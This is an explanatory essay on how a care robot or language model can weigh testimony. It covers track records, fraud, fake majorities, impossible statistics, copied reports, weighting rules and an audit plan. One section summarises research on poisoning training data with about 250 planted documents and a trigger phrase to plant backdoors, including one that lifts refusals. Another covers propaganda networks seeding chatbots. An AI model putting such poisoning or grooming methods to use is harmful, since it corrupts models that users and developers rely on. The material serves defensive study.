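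The robot could give every resident the same number of points to spend on volume, mealtimes and lighting. Exaggerating about the volume would leave Edith with less influence over something else. This wouldn't guarantee honesty, because residents might still spend few points on issues they expected to win anyway, but it would let them show strong feelings even if they had little money or had trouble walking.

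The robot would often do better to ask Edith why she wants the television louder. Her care plan can confirm that she is hard of hearing, and the robot can then offer her headphones, a solution it would never have found by watching people turn the dial.

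## Forged reputations, fake majorities and planted examples

Edith exaggerated, but she was one real resident setting one dial. Someone who wants more control over a robot can forge the signs it uses to decide whom to copy. A dishonest worker can build a good record to abuse it later, or back a guess with invented statistics. One person can pose as a crowd, and a stranger can plant text where developers collect training data.

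### Trust earned on small matters

Suppose a porter correctly answers 20 of a care robot's questions about where to find towels and wheelchairs. Under the counting rule for track records, his expected accuracy is 21/22, or 95%. He then says a resident wants him to look after her bank card, and the robot hands it over. When the robot finds out he lied, his expected accuracy falls only to 21/23, or 91%.

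The formula gives a person the same chance of being right about everything, but a fraudster's honesty depends on what he can gain by lying. The robot should therefore keep a separate record for matters where a lie would do serious harm. The porter would then have started at 50% on those matters, however many towels he had found, and the robot would have asked the resident before giving him her card.

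The robot can also consider fraud as an explanation. Suppose one person in 100 is a fraudster who tells the truth about small things and lies as soon as lying benefits them, while everyone else is right 95% of the time about everything. After 20 right answers, the probability that the porter is a fraudster rises from 1% to almost 3%, because most honest people would have made a mistake by then. After he lies about the card, it rises to 36%, which is high enough to justify keeping him away from anything valuable, although the lie hardly changes the result of the counting rule.

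A record without errors can also make a learner stop checking. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, tested 122 children aged four to seven. Those who had seen false statements looked at more evidence before judging a claim on a new subject, and the more falsehoods they had seen, the more they checked. This is a sensible use of effort, but a patient deceiver can exploit it by telling the truth until it is time to lie about something important. A robot should check a few claims at random even from its most reliable informants, and check every claim that would do serious harm if false.

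### Labels and first-hand experience

Reputations also spread by word of mouth. In *Updating Trust (Study 1)* (2022), Bhatti, Lane and Ronfard tested what happens when a label conflicts with a child's own experience. They told some of the 201 children, aged four to eight, that an informant was honest, told others that the informant was dishonest, and told a third group nothing either way. In each of 11 rounds, the informant looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child then guessed and saw where the sticker was. The informant was wrong in the first five rounds and right in the last six.

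*Updating Trust (Study 2)* used a less consistent informant, who was mostly wrong at first and mostly right later. All 144 children heard one of the two labels, but they came to rely more on their own experience of the informant than on the label. The researchers published both experiments in *Developmental Psychology* in 2024.

This can happen under the counting rule. Suppose a child treats the label as four imaginary answers, all correct for an honest informant and all wrong for a dishonest one. The figures below are for the first experiment.

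| Point in the game | Expected accuracy if labelled honest | If labelled dishonest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 83% | 17% | 67 points |
| After five wrong answers | 45% | 9% | 36 points |
| After six right answers as well | 65% | 41% | 24 points |

In an earlier study, *Preschoolers Continually Adjust Their Epistemic Trust Based on an Informant's Ongoing Accuracy*, Ronfard and Lane (2018) had 120 children play four rounds of a similar game with an informant who was wrong once. The children kept revising their trust as the game went on.

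Children can easily overcome labels in these games because they see the truth after every claim. A robot told that a nurse has good judgement about when to call a doctor may wait months for evidence, and the label will guide it until then.

Letting experience replace a label protects an honest person from a false accusation, but it also lets a dishonest person shed a deserved label by telling a few truths about small matters. Part of the solution is again to separate small matters from large ones and to ask whether the errors were deliberate, though learners may disagree about that. Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, found that children and adults both lost trust quickly after repeated errors, but only the adults almost unanimously thought the errors were deliberate.

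### Impossible statistics

A person with no track record can still sound like an expert. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether language models notice when an expert-sounding claim cannot be true. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave their own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, usually an analyst, supported its claim.

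In one version, the analyst had studied 2,400 customers and reported that 75% stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, so the reported interval of 0.06 points is almost 60 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require a sample of millions.

When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They caught an impossible result from an advertising trial only 0% to 23% of the time, because spotting it required specialist knowledge. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a developer could not simply discard whatever a model objected to.

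When the same claims appeared in a conversation, the models mostly stopped acting on the flaws. Adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the narrow interval in 29% of the customer trials, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. Jargon from an unrelated method, however, gave the analyst little more influence than a bare claim.

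Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The table shows how much influence the analyst had when all the other sources disagreed with the analyst. A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
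| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models, so the researchers are too pessimistic in concluding that such instructions produce blanket scepticism instead of discernment. But it also raised Qwen's and OLMo's trust in the impossible statistics, and the researchers point out that nobody could write such a list without already knowing what was wrong. A milder instruction to check whether the numbers were consistent reduced Opus 4.5's trust in impossible statistics by 0.24 and in valid ones by only 0.05, though most of the other models discriminated less well.

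The forged statistics had the most influence when the analyst stood alone. A robot that follows the earlier advice to hear a dissenter's reasons can therefore be misled by a dissenter who invents convincing ones. The results for single claims suggest that the system could defend itself by checking each source's figures separately, with a calculator, before it sees what anyone else thinks, but the researchers didn't test this.

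### One person posing as many

The median stopped Edith from controlling the television volume because each resident counted once. If she could submit five settings instead of one, there would be nine in all, and the middle one would be hers. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur called this a Sybil attack. He showed that a network of strangers can't realistically prevent it unless a trusted authority verifies each member's identity.

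Counting how many demonstrators agree fails when one person runs many accounts, for the same reason it fails when people copy each other. In the earlier medicine example, agreement among seven independent observers made their answer about 17 times as likely as the alternative. If one observer runs all seven accounts, the answer is only 1.5 times as likely. If that observer would have given the same answer whatever the truth was, the agreement provides no evidence.

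Language models may respond to how often a claim is repeated rather than how many people support it. Schuster and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred a social media post to a government table once the post appeared twice. They also varied how they presented two users who agreed. When each user had a separate copy of the same table, the models' answers shifted towards them by 34 percentage points on average. When one table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points. Because the models reacted mostly to repeated text, an attacker might not need a second account.

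Removing duplicates before the model reads them would help, but Schuster and colleagues warn against doing so without considering their sources. Two witnesses who separately report the same thing are better evidence than one, so a system needs to know where each report came from and how it arrived.

Tracing information to its source can also reveal that a site looks reputable only because of the pages that link to it. According to Riddle, an outlet that covers Russia, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference (Viginum) found that someone had inserted links to a network of propaganda sites into Wikipedia, which made the sites look more authoritative. A system that follows the links back will find the original site, even if a respectable page cites it.

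Authenticating users' identities deals with the fake accounts directly. A care home's robot may recognise all the residents, but an online service can't recognise all its users. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a solution in which a trusted issuer gives each person a single digital credential, which proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. This would stop one person from voting 50 times, but it wouldn't stop them from paying 50 others to vote the same way.

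Asking people separately, as the section on majorities suggested, is a weaker defence against a single operator running many accounts, because they can all give the same prepared answer. Follow-up questions make the fraud harder. If seven accounts claim to have seen a resident fall, the robot can ask each one where she was standing and who helped her up, and compare their answers with what it already knows.

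### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it, by planting documents in its training data to create a backdoor. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

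Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, but planting 100 did not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These results suggest that larger training sets are less safe, because they offer more places to hide the same few documents. Developers had usually thought of poisoning as a percentage of the training text, which would make larger sets safer.

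Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra text didn't protect them. It probably also matters that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the planted response.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model answers. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Llama to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 harmless ones or 100,000. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from contractors, who are demonstrators with direct influence over the model's behaviour.

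However, these backdoors were simple. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in pre-training would survive realistic safety training, or whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. The result also doesn't show that 250 stories about treacherous robots could change a model's character. Unlike a secret trigger, those stories would compete with all the other text about AI in the training data.

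Developers can filter the data, search the finished model for triggers, or train it further on clean text. Further training gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Filtering doesn't have to be perfect. If a filter caught 60% of 250 planted documents, it would leave 100, which was too few in these experiments. But an attacker who expected this could plant 625, so that 250 would remain after filtering.

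### Are propagandists grooming chatbots?

The best-known suspected case of planting involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) report the case that the targeting was deliberate.

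Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that case. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. They blame data voids, subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search turns up propaganda. In an informal test described in a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had used, and linked to fact-checkers.

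The two percentages are hard to compare. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting, so its 33% is a poor guide to ordinary use. Thirteen prompts are also too few to establish how often chatbots make mistakes. And a chatbot can cite a site without repeating its claims, as evidently happened in some of the answers that referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. NewsGuard focuses mostly on what the network is trying to do, while Alyukov and colleagues explain when chatbots repeat its claims. Lawfare argues that some falsehoods enter chatbots' answers through gaps in coverage and others through deliberate planting. This seems right, since anyone trying to groom a chatbot would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers, for the same reason that a backdoor works best with a phrase nobody else uses.

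Riddle describes a later study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that fits this view. Answers to questions about NATO or peace talks linked to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than answers to questions about Ukrainian refugees, and the language of the question made little difference.

Most of this evidence concerns pages that chatbots find by searching the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly two billion pages in each release.

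DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from these pages, because the training data for the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in 2023. It tested older propaganda instead. Llama completed an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word when given the opening, and the archive had saved that article at least 17 times. But Llama reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Chinese propaganda sites left little trace because the archive's software couldn't handle the way they loaded their text.

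DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models goes beyond its evidence. Developers may filter the pages out, and a model can memorise an article without adopting its opinions. DFRLab also says that full retraining is the only way to fix a model trained on poisoned data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data can help.

The problem persists when chatbots search the web. In July 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that researchers had again found mainstream chatbots citing Russian propaganda. The finding does not show whether anyone put the material online for chatbots to find.

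A developer can act without settling the dispute. Blocking known propaganda sites helps in either case, though new domains keep appearing, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. So does publishing reliable information on neglected subjects. Where no reliable information exists, the chatbot can say that it found only one source, or many copies of one.

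### Who pays for the defences

Suppose a care robot won't take anyone's word on a serious matter until their expected accuracy reaches 90%. A new agency nurse would need eight right answers in a row. If her first answer was wrong, she would need 17 right ones after it. Serious matters don't come up often, so she might leave before the robot listened to her. The robot could act on her word if a colleague confirmed it, but that would take the colleague's time, and there may be no colleague on a night shift.

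Identity checks exclude people who can't complete them, such as a resident with dementia who can't manage a login. They can also silence a care worker who wants to report abuse but fears losing her job. The robot could treat an anonymous report as a reason to investigate without counting it as a vote, so ten anonymous reports would start one investigation, no matter who sent them.

Demanding provenance favours people who leave written records. A resident who remembers that the night staff ignored her bell has no document to prove it. If two residents describe the same incident in the same words because they have discussed it, a system that merges similar reports may count them as one witness.

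People who speak plainly are already at a disadvantage. When Pradhan and Goley asked models which source they would rely on most, the models chose an analyst 7% to 36% of the time if the analyst made a bare claim, and 76% to 100% of the time if the analyst added a method and impossible statistics. A cleaner who says that a resident has stopped eating may therefore have less influence on a robot than someone who forges evidence. The robot can correct this by checking the resident's plate.

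Retraining a model to resist repetition also has a drawback. In Schuster and colleagues' small Gemma model, it weakened the model's preference for government information over unattributed information by more than a quarter. This effect was unintended, though some people might welcome it.

Filtering training data by reputation does the most harm to small publications and to languages with few websites. DFRLab expects propaganda to have more influence in languages other than English, where there is less good text to compete with it. A developer who responds by removing every unfamiliar site in such a language will also remove honest local reporting, leaving even less good text to compete with any propaganda planted later.

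## Combining the cues and testing the learner

Suppose an experienced nurse tells a care robot that a resident takes her tablet in the morning, while two agency workers say she takes it at night. A majority vote would ignore the nurse's better record. Always following the person with the best record would also be wrong, because enough weaker sources should outweigh a strong one. The robot needs to measure everyone's evidence on the same scale so it can weigh the nurse's report against the other two combined.

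### Weighting by the odds

For questions with a right answer, the best rule has been known since 1982, when Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published it. It assumes that the sources judge independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. The learner gives each source the weight

*weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))*

where *p* is the source's chance of being right, then picks the answer with the larger total. The part in brackets is the odds that the source is right, and adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying odds.

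If the nurse is right 90% of the time, her odds are 9 to 1 and her weight is 2.20. An agency worker who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.41. If two such workers disagree with the nurse, their combined weight is only 0.81, so the learner follows her. The odds that she is right are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or 80%.

| Independent 60% sources against the nurse | Odds that the nurse is right | Chance that she is right |
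|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 14% |

So it takes six such sources to outweigh her. If the robot already knows that most people take this tablet at night, it can add the odds of that as if they came from another source.

The robot has to estimate *p* from a track record. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that if every accuracy is equally likely at first, the best weight is

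*weight = log((right answers + 1) ÷ (wrong answers + 1))*

This matches the earlier counting formula for track records. Someone with four right answers out of four gets odds of 5 to 1. The raw proportion would give that person infinite weight, so nobody could outvote them.

A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its advice counts as evidence for the opposite. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned to combine 15 language models gave nine of them negative weights. Negative weights are risky with people. A liar who notices that the robot does the opposite of what he says can steer it by telling the truth, so it would be safer to ignore him.

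### Merging copies first

The rule fails if the sources aren't independent. If six agency workers are all repeating the same handwritten note, they count as one source, and the nurse's chance of being right is 86% instead of 44%. That source should get the weight of whoever wrote the note, however reliable the workers are, unless one of them checked what it said.

Sources can also be partly dependent, for example because they had the same training. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a group is worth:

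*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

Here *k* is the number of sources and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0.4, the six workers count as 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2 independent votes, so the nurse is back at about 80%.

Kohli had nine leading language models judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the models by accuracy, or using other established methods, closed at most 11% of gaps like this. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose, and many of the items divided them.

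A robot should merge sources based on where their information came from or how their errors match, and treat a shared label, such as the company that made a group of models, only as a reason to check. *Hidden Clones* (2026) argues that merging by label beats a plain count when members of a family share more errors than outsiders do, every family is usually right, and the families differ in size. But the first condition can fail, as *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that language models with a common training lineage shared no more errors than unrelated ones.

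Copied reports should be merged before a language model reads the evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave language models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. Adding a note that the copies were all one wire story made no significant difference to either model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when the note was included.

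In a test with 15,084 real news articles, the researchers inserted claims and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies it accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Ordinary text matching found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that an AI had reworded. A second method, which checks whether a later report names anyone or anything new, caught most AI rewrites but only 17% of ordinary stories derived from the same source. Neither method detects people who agree on a lie without copying each other's words.

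### Weights for norms

A person's reaction is evidence of a norm to the extent that it depends on whether someone broke a rule:

*weight = log(chance of the reaction if the act breaks a rule ÷ chance if it doesn't)*

In the television example, a resident's groan was 16 times as likely if the act broke a rule, which gives it a weight of 2.8. A visitor with no standing in the home might groan at 30% of violations and 20% of permitted acts, mostly because of habits learned elsewhere. The visitor's groan is then only 1.5 times as likely if the act broke a rule, which gives it a weight of 0.4, so it would take seven such visitors to outweigh one resident.

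A complainant's motives also affect how much weight a complaint should get. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) suggests treating a complaint against a direct rival differently from one against a distant agent. A care worker who wants a colleague's shifts may complain about her however she behaves, so the learner can infer little about the rules from the complaint.

Enforcement also has to reflect more than one person's anger. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) counts behaviour as normative only if there is a convention of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative. The robot should therefore treat ten workers who repeat a manager's statement that a rule exists as one source, but treat ten workers who each object when someone breaks the rule as ten people enforcing it, even if they all learned it from the manager.

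### Weights for values

When people disagree about values, a weight is the share of influence a person ought to have. Suppose the home agrees that the resident with poor balance gets 60% of the say over her walks, and her daughter and the nurse get 20% each. The 60% doesn't mean she is probably right, so the robot can't use it to calculate how confident to be.

The robot also should not adjust these shares based on who agrees with whom. That would give more influence to people in the majority, as happened with the workers who preferred the chair to the garden. Copying also matters less. If nine residents took their opinion about mealtimes from a tenth, all ten still hold it, and each should keep their share.

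In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe choosing whose values to include as a governance problem, which requires legitimate ways for affected people to contribute. They cite evidence that RLHF moved models towards the opinions of richer and better-educated people and away from those of older and religious people. The weight each group's opinions received depended on who happened to do the rating. Publishing the weights would at least give residents something to object to, and taking a weighted median would limit what anyone could gain by exaggerating.

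### When to ask or hold back

The total weight tells the robot how sure it can be about a fact. Whether that is sure enough depends on the stakes. The robot should ask someone when

*chance of being wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of asking*

When the nurse disagrees with two agency workers, the robot has a 20% chance of being wrong. If a mistake with the tablet is 100 times as bad as a call to the pharmacist, the robot should call. If they disagree about which mug the resident likes, it can act without asking and apologise if it is wrong.

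The robot should also ask someone whose answer could change its decision. Another agency worker could only reduce the odds from 4 to 2.7, so the robot would still follow the nurse. A single new source could reverse the decision only if it is right more than 80% of the time.

Short track records are another reason for the learner to hold back. Berend and Kontorovich give a rule under which the learner declines to decide when its records are too weak, and they prove a limit on how often it will decide and be wrong. With five sources, keeping that limit at 10% takes 2,500 checked answers from each, which is too many for a care home.

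Some language models accept fewer lies when they can answer "unsure". In Metales and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the lies after one report when it had to answer true or false, but 11% when it could also answer "unsure". Three copies of the report raised that rate to 59%. Phi4 accepted more lies with the "unsure" option than without it.

### Revising weights as norms shift

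Old evidence becomes less useful as people and customs change. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model what happens when an AI assistant learns a person's values and also influences them. The assistant updates its estimate at each step:

*new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × the person's current values*

If the learning rate λ (lambda) is 0.1, the latest seven observations make up about half of the estimate. Meanwhile, two forces act on the person's values. The assistant pulls them towards its estimate with strength α (alpha), and experience pulls them towards whatever suits current conditions with strength *w*. If conditions change at a steady pace, the person ends up behind by

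*lag in steps = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)*

The table uses the paper's default of 0.05 for *w*. Its second row has the default values of α and λ.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Learning rate (λ) | Person's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 30 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 50 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 130 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 42 steps |

An assistant that learns slowly and has a strong influence therefore keeps people attached to their old values, which the researchers call value lock-in. People may not notice, because in the model they use the assistant more when it agrees with them. After a sudden change in one simulation, strongly influenced people stayed far behind but kept using their assistants. However, the simulation ended 120 steps after the change, and the basic equations imply that these people would eventually catch up if conditions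 stayed the same.

The proposed remedy is to reduce the assistant's influence and raise its learning rate whenever the person falls behind. Reducing the influence alone isn't enough, because the outdated estimate later pulls the person back.

This remedy assumes that the assistant can tell which values suit current conditions, and that the change is for the better. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful from harmful change. If staff stop answering the night bell after job cuts, a robot that adapts quickly will learn that nobody answers it.

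A care robot could learn new seating habits within days but ask the residents or an inspector before dropping a rule that protects someone. It should also let evidence about a rule fade each time the rule applies, rather than each day. Otherwise it will forget what it learned from one annual fire drill before the next.

### Swapping one cue at a time

A designer who has chosen the weights still needs to know whether the system uses them. The designer can test this by swapping one cue between two sources, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the system's choice changes. This is better than asking the system, which is unreliable. It is also better than counting how often the system changes its answer, as many of the conformity experiments did, because the count doesn't show which cue caused the change.

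Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran such tests on 13 language models. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios, 300 of them tightly controlled, and asked every model 48 separate questions about each one. In one scenario, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which location had more support. Then they swapped the two records and asked again.

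*effect of the swap = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it*

An effect of 100 points means the model always switched to the source with the better record, and zero means the swap made no overall difference. The researchers measured other cues the same way. The table gives the results for the 300 controlled scenarios, with all effects in percentage points.

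| Model | Identified the better record | Record swapped | Clearer evidence | Separate instead of shared evidence | More recent event | Placed first in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
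| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 11.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 39.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.8% | 4.7 | 15.1 | 0.9 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
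| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.0% | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | – | – | – | – | – |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the source with the better record, but its choices didn't change when the records were swapped. GPT-5.4 was just as good at identifying the better source but hardly used that information, though it responded strongly to whether reports came from separate evidence. When a trusted record settled the question, every model except the two smallest was right at least 96% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed these differences.

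Zhang and colleagues don't say which answer is right in the unsettled cases, but it follows from the log-odds rule. A record of seven out of eight gives odds of 4 to 1, while four out of eight gives even odds, so a learner with no other evidence should always follow the better source. GPT-6 Sol's 100 points is therefore the ideal result, and Claude Opus 4.7's 33 isn't a sensible compromise. But the test records only choices, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Sol was about 80% sure, as it should have been, or certain.

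The identification scores also slightly overstate the models' ability. When both sources had been right seven times out of eight, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie only 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 4.3%. The comparison between companies is slightly uneven too, because the Qwen and InternVL models ran without step-by-step reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' own settings.

A model's use of a cue can depend on how a test presents it. Separate evidence made a difference of only 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol in one test, but 42.3 points in another, which compared a second messenger who passed on the same record as the first with one who brought a new record. The first result alone would suggest that the model ignores copying. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17.3 points when the same messenger repeated a report, which added no evidence.

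### What made models use the record

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. They restated the relevant facts just before the question, first in prose and then as an organised ledger. In a final version, they added to the ledger a principle that the model should consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and should not treat repeats of the same evidence as confirmation. The table shows the effect of swapping the records, in percentage points, across all 500 scenarios.

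| What the researchers added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and stating the principle helped them most. Organising the facts made little further difference to this cue. The records still had no effect on the smallest model, though the principle made it respond more to separate evidence (58.2 points, up from 36.2 with the ledger alone). All three models remained 100% accurate when a trusted record settled the question.

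The changes also had side effects. Restating the facts in prose made both larger models respond about 14 points less to separate evidence, and the principle more than reversed that drop. Even the irrelevant text made them less sensitive to the order of the reports. A developer who tests only the cue they meant to fix could miss these side effects.

Qwen3.8-27B wasn't part of this experiment. In a separate test, the researchers told it exactly how many times each source had been right, and its choices still didn't change.

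### An audit plan

An auditor can build a similar test for a care robot's language model. Each scenario below has two versions that differ only in the cue being tested.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the choice should do | Pass mark (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which source has the better history | Both claims | Follow the better history | Entirely above 80 points |
| Which source has prestige | One source's clearly better history | Stay the same | Entirely within ±5 points |
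| Which source shares the model's group label | One source's clearly better history | Stay the same | Entirely within ±5 points |
| Majority grows from two to ten independent 60% sources | One 90% source on the other side | Move to the majority | Entirely above 80 points |
| Majority grows from two to ten copies of one report | One 90% source on the other side | Stay the same | Entirely within ±5 points |
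| Ten 60% sources report separately or copy one report | One 90% source on the other side | Follow the ten only if they are separate | Entirely above 80 points |

The prestige and group tests need sources with unequal histories. If the histories were tied, even a small, reasonable preference for the admired source would decide every case. The model also has to pass all six tests, because a model that always picked the first name it read could pass every test in which the choice should stay the same.

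The number of scenarios depends mostly on the tests with the ±5 mark. Suppose 10% of choices change for no good reason, equally often in each direction. To give an unbiased model a 90% chance of passing one of these tests, the auditor needs

*scenarios = 0.10 × (1.96 + 1.645)² ÷ 0.05² = 520*

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 1.645 from the 90% chance of passing. With 300 scenarios, the number in Zhang and colleagues' controlled set, an unbiased model would fail almost half the time. Because there are three such tests, 700 scenarios for each is better. An unbiased model then has a 92% chance of passing all three. Six tests, each with 700 scenarios in two versions, come to 8,400 questions, about a third of the number Zhang and colleagues asked each model.

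The 80-point threshold is a judgement, and a designer could defend a higher one. On the published results for history, only GPT-6 Sol and Kimi-K2.6 would reach 80 points. The auditor should vary the order of the sources and answers, use a new conversation for each question, and ask separately which source has the better history. If the model can't identify that source, the developer should present the records more clearly. If it can identify the source but doesn't use the records, a weighting principle may help.

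To test norms, the auditor can swap which of two equally common acts people object to, and check that the robot avoids the one they now object to. The costly-copying test can then show whether it also drops useless habits. To test values, the auditor can swap what the resident and her daughter want, and check that the robot's choice follows the shares the home agreed on.

The developer should repeat the audit after any change to the model or its instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a ledger and a short principle moved Qwen3.6-27B by 60 points.
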